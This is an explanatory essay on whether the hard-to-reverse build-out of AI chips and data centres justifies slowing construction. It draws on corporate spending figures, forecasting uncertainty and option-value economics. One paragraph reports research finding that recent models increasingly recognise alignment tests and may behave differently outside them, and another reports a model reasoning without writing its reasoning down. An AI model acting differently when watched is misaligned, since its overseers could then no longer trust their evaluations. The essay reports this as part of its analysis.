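# Irreversible AI infrastructure as a reason for caution

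## What is the argument, and what does it mean to call AI infrastructure irreversible?

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, chip factories, power supply and financing needed to develop and use artificial intelligence. Companies are building more of it every month. One argument for caution says they should slow down until people know more, because nobody can yet tell what the AI systems that run on the new equipment will be able to do, and the equipment is hard to get rid of once it exists. People who later decide they want less AI, or a different kind, may find the change very expensive or impossible.

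Written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. More infrastructure speeds up AI development.
2. Nobody yet knows what the resulting systems will be able to do.
3. Infrastructure is hard to undo once it exists.
4. Building now therefore removes options that people would otherwise have later.
5. Waiting would bring knowledge that helps people choose among those options.

Therefore companies should build more slowly, or later.

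The conclusion does not strictly follow from the five premises. Someone could accept them all and still want to build at full speed, because delay has drawbacks that may outweigh the value of the knowledge gained by waiting. Economists call the value of being able to choose later "option value", and the argument amounts to a claim that it is large here. The premises also leave open whether the coming systems will be dangerous, so an optimist about AI could accept them all.

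### What the companies are building

AI infrastructure starts with chip factories. The most advanced ones belong mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. The chips go into servers and the servers into data centres, which need power plants and grid connections or, increasingly, gas turbines on site. Loans, leases and contracts to buy equipment years ahead finance all this. The product is compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models.

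The most useful public figures on scale come from the quarterly results of four American companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion for July to September 2026, 84% above the same quarter of 2025. The four companies forecast $720–740 billion for all of 2026. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) breaks this down into about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Microsoft had lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

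These totals are only a rough guide to spending on AI infrastructure. They include some spending unrelated to AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, and not all of that serves AI. The totals also leave out every other company's spending, and money the four have promised but not yet spent. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, as Fitzgerald notes, more than four times its forecast capital spending for the year.

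Plans for later years are much less firm. An essay on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey of $6.7 trillion in capital spending by 2030. It also cites an estimate that requests to connect data centres to the American grid outnumber the data centres that will be built by five or ten to one, since a developer may apply in several places for a single project and a request doesn't commit anyone to build. The argument about irreversibility is strongest for what companies have built or signed contracts for, which is much less than they have announced.

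### How much does infrastructure speed up AI?

A simple model in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, helps to show what the first premise claims. Cotra treats the capability of an AI system as "effective compute", the product of two things: the compute that goes into training, and "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms that let developers get the same result from fewer chips. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

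growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in compute multipliers

Progress at the AI company Anthropic roughly doubled in speed in the year to October 2026. Cotra estimates that if better software caused this, compute multipliers must have been growing about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If training compute kept growing at the same rate, this estimate implies that bigger training runs had supplied a third to a half of the earlier progress, and better algorithms the rest.

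Improving algorithms also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that research labour and compute for experiments matter equally, in a Cobb–Douglas form, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With labour fixed, more compute for experiments brings diminishing returns, and four times as much would double the rate of discovery. Where AI systems do some of the research labour, that labour runs on chips as well.

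So the first premise looks true, but the link between construction and progress is weaker than one-to-one. Two reactions to the latest data from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, support this. In a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that a very large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes OpenAI's sudden improvement to the company fixing long-standing problems in its training, applying two years of ordinary research at once, and then drawing on compute it had not been using. If that is right, halting new construction in 2025 might not have prevented the jump.

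### What "before capabilities are understood" means in late 2026

The second premise is that developers cannot reliably forecast what their next systems will be able to do or fully explain how their current systems work.

On forecasting, the most striking recent evidence concerns pretraining loss. A language model first learns by predicting text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

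loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal figures in November 2026: Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training a predictor on a very large body of data is the real source of a model's intelligence, and calls this process "less interpretable" than the ordinary design of software.

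In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A forecast made at the end of 2025 by extending the first line would have been badly wrong within months.

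The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the break is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase reports both points but doubts that an artefact explains the result.

Even if the measurement is sound and researchers learn to forecast loss well, they would still not know what a model with a given loss can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked on the same data that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, yet its models improved enormously. Most of the gain came from later stages of training, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its successes shape its future behaviour. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had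 roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be straight after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning altogether.

Other measures of capability show different trends from loss, and from each other. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to reasoning models. But the new break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in ECI or MCI, two broad indices of capability. METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they turn a longer output into a better answer, which would explain the mismatch between loss and the indices. Techkoll's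 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note.

Some AI progress is predictable. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates models by how long a human would need for the tasks they can complete, and it has kept growing exponentially on tasks with a checkable answer. Progress on other tasks is less predictable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasts of AI's effects depend largely on how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that calls for judgement, which remains an open question. Kinniment, Shetty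 and colleagues, who ran the update, say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave differently outside it. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

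Interpretability research, which aims to look inside the models, could get round these problems, but recent changes in priorities suggest that two of the best-placed groups in the world do not expect a full explanation of how models work soon enough to rely on it. Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years towards a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that the team had moved most of its effort to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. These changes do not prove that full explanation is impossible. An easier source of insight, the readable reasoning that models often write out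 before they answer, is also getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down.

Some of the ignorance exists because developers keep information private. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company withheld from the public most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Waiting by itself would not make that evidence public. Even full access did not resolve the uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

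Construction takes longer than any of this. Meta has committed to part of the cost of data centres in Texas and Louisiana. It will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029, and nobody can say what models will run there.

### Four senses of "irreversible"

A decision is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or can undo it only with great difficulty or expense. Irreversibility comes in degrees, and writers on AI infrastructure use the word in at least four senses. A decision can be irreversible in one sense but not another.

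In the most literal, physical sense, something is irreversible if nobody can take it apart and restore what was there before. Data centres are mostly reversible in this sense, since a demolition crew can remove one. The carbon dioxide from the gas turbines that power a data centre is a better example of something irreversible, because closing the site does not remove it from the air.

In the economic sense, a decision is irreversible when the money spent on it can't be recovered. Purchase commitments like Alphabet's can make spending irreversible before any servers arrive, though how binding they are depends on the terms of each contract. A decision can also be reversible for an investor but not for society. If a company regrets buying chips and sells them to a rival at a good price, it has reversed its decision, but the world still has as much compute as before. A healthy market in used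 chips therefore makes the investment more reversible for the buyer but doesn't help people who want there to be less compute. It may even leave them worse off, because investors take bigger risks when they can sell later.

A decision is politically irreversible when people could reverse it but nobody with the power to do so will choose to. In November 2026 the American president intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, attributes this to a steep fall in the stock market. If that is right, a government that acts so quickly to protect the value of AI companies would presumably be slow to order a halt that reduced it. But this is one commentator's account of one episode, and there is evidence on the other side. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders,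 2026) reports that more than 100 American communities have stopped data-centre construction, although stopping a project that has not begun is much easier than closing one that pays local taxes.

The last sense is strategic. One company's construction leads its rivals to build, and their data centres remain even if the first company changes its mind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also pause, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said something similar in February. As these statements show, each developer's choice depends on the others'. Strategic irreversibility is therefore conditional, because an agreement among all the firms might reverse a build-up that no single firm can.

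Much disagreement about premise 3 arises because people switch between these senses. For example, a critic may point out that data centres can close or change hands, which concerns the physical and economic senses. If a defender replies that nobody will ever close them, that is a claim about politics and strategy, which requires a different kind of evidence that is much harder to collect.

### The building and what happens inside it

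Even if a data centre could never be taken down, its existence alone would not remove any choice about AI. Its operators could use it to train a more powerful model, run existing models for customers, host ordinary websites or carry out safety research, or they could leave it idle. The steps that people fear they could not reverse are mostly things done with the infrastructure, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work), which nobody can recall once others have downloaded them. A developer could take that step with the chips that exist today.

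Premise 4 therefore needs a reason why permanent equipment would make its uses permanent too. The most obvious candidate is financial pressure. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Companies in that position want revenue from what they have built, and once the chips are paid for, running them costs little compared with leaving them idle.

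That is a good reason to expect heavy use, but a weaker reason to expect any particular use. While customers want more capacity than the companies can supply, a data centre can pay for itself by running existing models, and a rule against training more powerful ones would preserve much of that income. Pachocki, for example, wants developers to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Kaplan is open to shared measures but warns that limits on loss alone have drawbacks. Neither idea requires anyone to stop building data centres.

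So whether the link holds depends on how much people trust such limits to last. People who expect them to last can be fairly relaxed about construction, but those who expect companies or governments to drop them under pressure will not want the capacity built at all, because repealing a rule is easier than building a data centre.

### Who makes the argument

Some AI safety researchers accept nearly all of the argument. They worry about control, because as advanced chips and the knowledge to make them spread, it becomes harder to be sure that nobody is training something dangerous. A few want governments to halt construction and also dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them.

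Legislators have taken up a broader version of the argument. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a federal moratorium on AI data centres. The moratorium would end only when stated conditions are met, including safety as well as protection for workers, electricity prices, communities and the environment.

Environmental and community groups are the most numerous, and many have reasons unrelated to uncertainty about what AI will be able to do. More than 200 groups called for a national moratorium in December 2025. The essay on Common Dreams lists complaints about gas plants and their emissions, turbines that pollute the air in poor neighbourhoods, and a single site in Pennsylvania that will take 40% of its town's spare water. Higher electricity bills are a frequent complaint in the wider debate. The essay also includes an argument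 for waiting, but much of the uncertainty in it is commercial. Nobody knows how much demand for AI there will be, and if the boom collapses, much of the new power won't be needed.

These allies would accept different remedies. The essay's author suggests that developers who build should supply their own new clean energy. A data centre that ran on its own solar farm, used little water and did not raise household bills would answer most local objections, but it could still train the same models.

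## When does irreversibility make waiting the better choice?

Two economics papers reached much the same result about irreversible decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered whether to develop a tract of land or preserve it. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

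Planners usually judge a project like the road by listing the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and going ahead if the average is above zero. This treats the decision as now or never. But planners who leave the forest standing this year can still build the road next year, while building it now destroys the forest for good. Waiting therefore lets them use anything they learn during the year about traffic or the forest's value. Comparing averages ignores this advantage and so favours building too much. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain payoffs with their averages take irreversible steps more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists call this reason for waiting the irreversibility effect.

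A manual on cost–benefit analysis from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives three conditions for waiting to be the better choice: the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more before taking it. People who argue for caution over AI infrastructure claim that all three hold. The third is easy to overlook, but if there is nothing more to learn, waiting only delays a decision that will be just as uncertain later, even when the step is permanent.

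The 1974 result corrects a bias in a common method. It does not show that irreversible projects are bad, and large enough losses from delay can still outweigh the correction.

### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" for the expected gain from information that arrives before an irreversible step is taken. They added "quasi" because environmental economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative.

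Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. There are two periods. B₁ is the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, and each depends on whether the project exists (1) or not (0). B₂ also depends on θ, an unknown fact about the world that comes to light at the start of the second period. E stands for the average over the possible values of θ. Three plans are worth comparing:

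build now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

wait, then decide with the news: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

wait, then decide without news: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Quasi-option value is the difference between the two ways of waiting:

quasi-option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

A decision-maker with news can pick the better action in each case and then average the results, while one without it has to average first and pick one action for every case. The difference, which is the value of the news, can't be negative because someone who has the news can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The formula doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, used the average and so left this value out.

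Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck came to a similar idea from finance in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that could build a factory has a similar option, since it can pay a known cost for an asset of uncertain value. Building uses up that option, so the full cost of building today is the money spent plus the option's value. A project that only covers the money spent isn't yet worth starting.

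### An example with numbers

Suppose that building a large AI data centre now has a 0.8 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.2 probability of losing 300. Waiting a year shrinks both the gain and the loss by a tenth. The units and all the figures are invented.

| Plan | Good outcome (0.8) | Bad outcome (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, build | 90 | −270 | 18 |
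| Wait a year, learn the truth, build only if it is good | 90 | 0 | 72 |

An analyst who compares building now only with never building will build, because building now is worth 20 on average. So will one who considers waiting but ignores what the year might reveal, because waiting then appears to be worth only 18. But if the year reveals the truth, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. Quasi-option value is therefore 72 − 18 = 54, which equals the expected loss that the news makes it possible to avoid, 0.2 × 270.

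Fisher argues that this quantity and Dixit and Pindyck's option to postpone are formally the same, but in this example they differ slightly. The right to postpone raises the value of the best available plan from 20 to 72, so it is worth 52, which is 2 less than the first quantity. That difference is the amount by which building now beats waiting without news. Fisher's proof cancels this term, which is valid only when waiting would be the better plan even without news. The difference grows with the cost of delay.

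Now suppose the data centre is easier to undo. After running it for a year, the owners learn which case they are in, and in the bad case they can close it at a total loss of 40 instead of 300. Building now is then worth 80 − 0.2 × 40 = 72, the same as waiting, so 40 is the break-even loss. With a smaller loss, building now is better, even though the bad outcome is as likely as before.

That calculation depends on the owners actually closing the data centre. Even if closing it cost nothing, they would have to do so in about 87% of the bad cases for building now to match waiting. Political irreversibility therefore affects the calculation, because a data centre that is cheap to close is still nearly irreversible if nobody will agree to close it.

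A year's wait may also produce no new information. If it reveals the truth with probability r and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 18 + 54r. This exceeds 20 when r is above 2/54, or about 4%, so on these figures even a small chance of learning the truth justifies the delay.

How much of this depends on the figures? Write p for the probability of the bad outcome, G for the gain, L for the loss and c for the share of every payoff that a year's delay costs. If the year is certain to reveal the truth, waiting is better than building an irreversible project now when

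c(1 − p)G < pL

The left side is the expected gain lost by waiting, and the right side is the expected loss avoided. In the example these are 8 and 60, so the preference for waiting is fairly robust. To reverse it, delay would have to reduce every payoff by more than 75%, or the probability of the bad outcome would have to be below about 3%.

The 4% figure is much more sensitive to the example's assumptions. It is so low because building now and waiting blindly are almost equally good in the example, so a little information is enough to make waiting better. If the probability of the bad outcome is 5% instead of 20%, building now is worth 80 and waiting blindly 72, and waiting is better only if there is at least a 59% chance of learning the truth during the year. If the probability is 2%, building now is better even if the truth is certain to come out.

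If the probability is 30%, building now has an average value of −20, which is reason enough to reject it without considering irreversibility. Irreversibility can change the decision only when the average favours building, so the argument is most relevant to people who are fairly optimistic about AI. Someone who already expects AI infrastructure to do more harm than good has a simpler reason to oppose it.

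The example also counts all gains and losses, no matter who they fall on. A company that would keep the gain of 100 but bear none of the loss of 300 values building now at 80 and waiting at 72, so it builds. The example also assumes that people can learn the truth whether or not anyone builds. If they can learn it only by building and using AI systems, r is zero for those who wait. How much people learn by building or by waiting is one of the main things economists have to assume when they model AI.

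### Exceptions to the irreversibility effect

The original result covers a choice between building and not building. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, noted that some conclusions need changing when the choice is how much to build.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general test for such choices, and the example above shows the idea behind it. News changes the probability people give to the good outcome. The value of having built rises in a straight line with that probability. The value of still being free to choose is zero while building looks bad and then rises, so its graph bends upwards. News leaves the average probability at 0.8 but spreads the possible probabilities towards 0 and 1. This raises the average height of a graph that bends upwards but not of a straight line, so the prospect of news makes waiting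 more valuable without changing the value of building.

When people are choosing how much to build, let x be the amount they build today, ξ their beliefs after the news, and J(x, ξ) the best value they can then achieve. The slope of J with respect to x is the value of having built a little more. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates the test in terms of this slope. If the slope is a concave function of ξ (its graph bends downwards), better information lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged. If the slope is convex, better information raises the best x or leaves it unchanged. Many realistic problems fit neither description, and the test is then inconclusive.

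Climate change is the best-studied of these. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. Economists had argued that the prospect of better information justified cutting emissions more today, so Epstein's work could not settle whether they were right. In some cases in Ulph and Ulph's model, the prospect of learning justifies higher emissions now.

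Emissions limit what later generations can do, as in the 1974 papers, but they also accumulate and cause harm directly. People who expect to know more later can plan to cut emissions sharply if the damage turns out to be serious, which reduces the need to cut before they know. The limit on later choices may matter less than it seems. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, point out that being unable to remove carbon from the air constrains people only if they would one day want emissions below zero, and consider this unlikely. Similarly, being unable to reduce the number of data centres matters if people later want fewer than exist, but not if they only want slower growth.

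Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, points out that spending on pollution control can be irreversible too. Someone who expects to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, but may also want to spend less on pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary and the money can't be recovered. When the cost of restraint is partly sunk, the prospect of learning can therefore justify either stricter or looser policy.

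Attitudes to risk matter too. Gollier and colleagues model a society that consumes a product which may turn out to be toxic. Its wellbeing is

u(c₁) + v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

where c₁ and c₂ are consumption in the two periods, x is the unknown harm per unit and δ is the share of the first period's consumption that is still toxic in the second. Researchers learn about x between the periods. Better research has two effects on how much people should consume before the results come in. A better-informed society can expect to do better later, so it worries less about the future and consumes more now. But research can also bring very good or very bad news, which makes the future more variable, and people who like to save against uncertainty will consume less now.

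The balance depends on two properties of the function v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much they save when the future becomes riskier. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, better research justifies more restraint now if P is greater than 2A, and less if P is smaller. In a standard family of functions where a single number, γ, measures relative risk aversion, P is greater than 2A only when γ is below 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the high returns on shares. So, contrary to what most people would expect, those who strongly dislike risk may have less reason to hold back while they wait for research.

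In the model, irreversibility strengthens the case for restraint but doesn't always decide it. With γ = 0.5, Gollier and colleagues found that going from no information to the most informative research they considered cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4. When they added a rule that nobody could remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed, the level fell to less than 2. With γ = 2, more information raised early consumption without the rule, but with it, a little more information sometimes lowered consumption and sometimes raised it. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich accept that irreversibility supports the intuition in favour of caution, but call that intuition's economic basis weak because of the other effects.

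Narain and colleagues think this literature makes exceptions to the irreversibility effect look more common than they are. If a problem fails a test like that of Gollier and colleagues, more restraint is not guaranteed, but the effect may still hold. Narain and colleagues also trace one of Epstein's exceptions, a problem about saving, to an unwillingness to shift consumption between periods. In their simulations, a strong dislike of risk did not produce the exception by itself. The effect holds if benefits simply add up over time, as they do in most assessments of investments.

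Their other example shows that keeping options open can mean building more. A firm must choose its machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm keeps the widest range of possible output by having few machines. If they can't, it keeps the widest range by having many.

The 1974 result fits the decision to build a single data centre quite well, because the choice is close to all or nothing and the owners can add up the payoffs in money. The exceptions matter more for the pace of construction in a whole country. That choice is a matter of degree, the risks may grow with the total stock of compute, and the stakes may be large enough for society's attitude to risk to matter. At that scale, the prospect of learning more later is not enough to establish that people should build less now.

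### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Restraint can also be hard to undo. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998; journal version 2000) examines when a government should limit a pollutant. Lasting damage is a reason to act early. But a limit forces companies to spend money they can't recover, for example on filters for power stations, which is a reason to wait until the government knows whether the damage is serious. An ordinary cost–benefit analysis leaves out both considerations, so relying on one may lead the government to act too late or too early.

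In the paper's main model, the harm done by each ton of pollution fluctuates unpredictably, and nobody ever learns its future course for certain. Ending emissions has a large sunk cost. With the figures Pindyck chose, an ordinary analysis would recommend acting once the harm reached $16 a ton per year. If the harm typically fluctuates by 20% a year, the government should wait until it reaches $32, and if it fluctuates by 40%, until it reaches about $60. More uncertainty is therefore a reason to delay restraint in this model. Part of the effect comes from assuming that the policy is all or nothing. The threshold is lower if the pollutant lasts longer in the environment.

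*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a simpler model in which adopting a policy now and waiting are almost equally good. The policy costs $2 billion and prevents an average of $2.5 billion in damage, so an ordinary analysis favours adopting it at once. In ten years the government will learn whether the annual harm is $10 or $30 a ton, each equally likely. Adopting the policy now gives up the chance to avoid its cost, and that chance is worth $1.33 billion. Adopting now also prevents pollution that waiting would allow, a benefit of $1.24 billion. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million.

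Small changes to the assumptions make immediate action better than waiting. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, immediate action is better by $162 million. Irreversibility only partly explains this, because a longer-lasting pollutant also does more damage in total. Immediate action would also be better, by $98 million, if the government could recover 90% of the policy's cost by dropping it after ten years. So the less it costs to reverse a decision, whether to adopt a restriction or build a data centre, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it.

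If the possible harms are $0 and $40 instead of $10 and $30, the average is the same but the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. Pindyck attributes this to a "good news principle", under which the value of waiting to act depends only on the case in which the harm turns out to be small and the government would regret its spending. The severity of the other case doesn't matter as long as the average stays the same. For someone deciding whether to build, the principle is reversed, and all 54 units of quasi-option value in the data-centre example come from the bad outcome.

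Both irreversibilities apply to a limit on AI construction. The limit might prevent lasting harm, but it would also cause some lasting losses. Companies might lose what they had spent on half-finished sites, and nobody could recover the benefits that AI would have brought during the delay, such as the tenth of every payoff lost by waiting in the data-centre example. Under the theory, both sides have a reason to wait, one before building and the other before restricting, so the choice depends on the size of the losses. Economists who have simulated climate policy disagree about which irreversibility matters more there, even though the costs of controlling emissions have been measured far better than the costs of restraining AI.

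### When nobody can give probabilities

Everything so far relies on probabilities. Quasi-option value is a difference between two averages, so calculating it requires probabilities. Many people doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on AI turning out badly.

A rough estimate of the probability is sometimes enough to decide. In the data-centre example, if the year is certain to reveal the truth, waiting is better whenever the chance of the bad outcome is above about 3%. People who put that chance at 10% or at 50% should therefore both wait. But a plausible range of 1% to 30% is too wide to settle the decision, because it includes the threshold. At 1%, building now is worth 96 and waiting 89. At 30%, building now is worth −20 and waiting 63.

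Many people faced with a range like that give extra weight to its unfavourable end, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich treat it as a separate ground for precaution, alongside irreversibility and the saving motive. Someone who judged each plan by its worst average within the range would wait, because that average is −20 for building now and 63 for waiting. But ambiguity doesn't always favour waiting. If the range ran only from 1% to 3%, building now would be slightly better at every probability in it.

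Some decision rules don't use probabilities. One is to choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Building now could yield −300, while waiting for the truth would yield at least 0, so this rule favours waiting. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the gap between a plan's result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. The largest regret is 10 for waiting for the truth (90 instead of 100) and 300 for building now, so this rule also favours waiting.

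These rules favour caution because of the size of the possible loss, whereas Arrow, Fisher and Henry favoured it because waiting gives a chance to learn. Even if no information were ever coming, both rules would still favour not building the data centre, because never building yields at worst 0 and leaves a regret of at most 100. An argument based on them could therefore justify never building, rather than only waiting.

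The rules also depend on which outcomes people think to include. Waiting looks safe in the example only because its worst outcome is 0. If waiting could lead to a disaster, say because a less careful rival went ahead, the rule of choosing the plan with the least bad worst outcome might no longer favour waiting. If nobody has yet thought of the most important consequences of AI, no table of payoffs will include them. Keeping options open may still be sensible then, but nobody can say how long a delay that would justify.

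## What do economic models of AI say about the right speed?

Several economists have applied the theory of irreversible decisions to AI. Their advice ranges from adopting AI gradually over decades to adopting it faster in order to learn about it. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how people find out whether AI is harmful.

Some knowledge of a technology's risks comes with time, even if nobody scales the technology up (learning by waiting), and some comes only from building and using it (learning by doing). Delay has the value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described only to the extent that people learn by waiting.

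### Why adoption might start slowly and then speed up

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one, such as generative AI, whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If there is a disaster, it starts at a random date, and every sector using the new technology then begins to cause damage. Some sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others cannot. They suggest that schools, for example, may be unable to withdraw language models even after it is clear that the models harm learning. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system.

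Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A planner who cares about the whole of society should move a sector to the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Here Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and gₒ and gₙ are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ measures the damage it would do there. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector would be stuck, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the sector's gain this year from using the new technology. The right side is the chance that the sector is caught by a disaster this year, multiplied by all its losses from then on.

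Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a 20% initial probability of disaster and an average wait of 20 years before it strikes. Half of the sectors would be stuck with the new technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years. Their formula implies that no sector should adopt for roughly the first 18 years, half should have adopted by year 35, and the rest should follow within about eight years.

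Adoption accelerates because a sector's expected damage is its potential damage multiplied by the probability of disaster. When the probability falls from 8% to 4%, sectors that could do roughly twice as much net damage become acceptable. A fall from 4% to 2% doubles the acceptable damage again. So more sectors become acceptable even though the probability falls by fewer points each year. This result depends on sectors differing in how much damage they could do. If they differ instead in how useful the technology is to them, learning favours adoption that slows over time.

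The most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. If it improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. Discounting makes later damage count for less, but growth makes that damage larger, and the two effects nearly cancel when the growth rate is close to the discount rate of 4%. A net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 71 at the lower growth rate and 500 at the higher one. The total benefits of a fast-growing technology are also so large that a short delay barely reduces them.

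This result has limits. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the output it gets from the new technology, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Even with large damage, faster growth calls for slower adoption only after a while. In the example, the faster-growing technology should enter its first sectors after about 9 years instead of 18, because its lead over the old one widens more quickly. The model also doesn't work for growth above the discount rate, because the benefits would then be infinite. That excludes the very fast growth some people expect from AI.

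In the model, private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy, so the platform might be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A tax that differs by sector would correct both problems. If that is impractical, the government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

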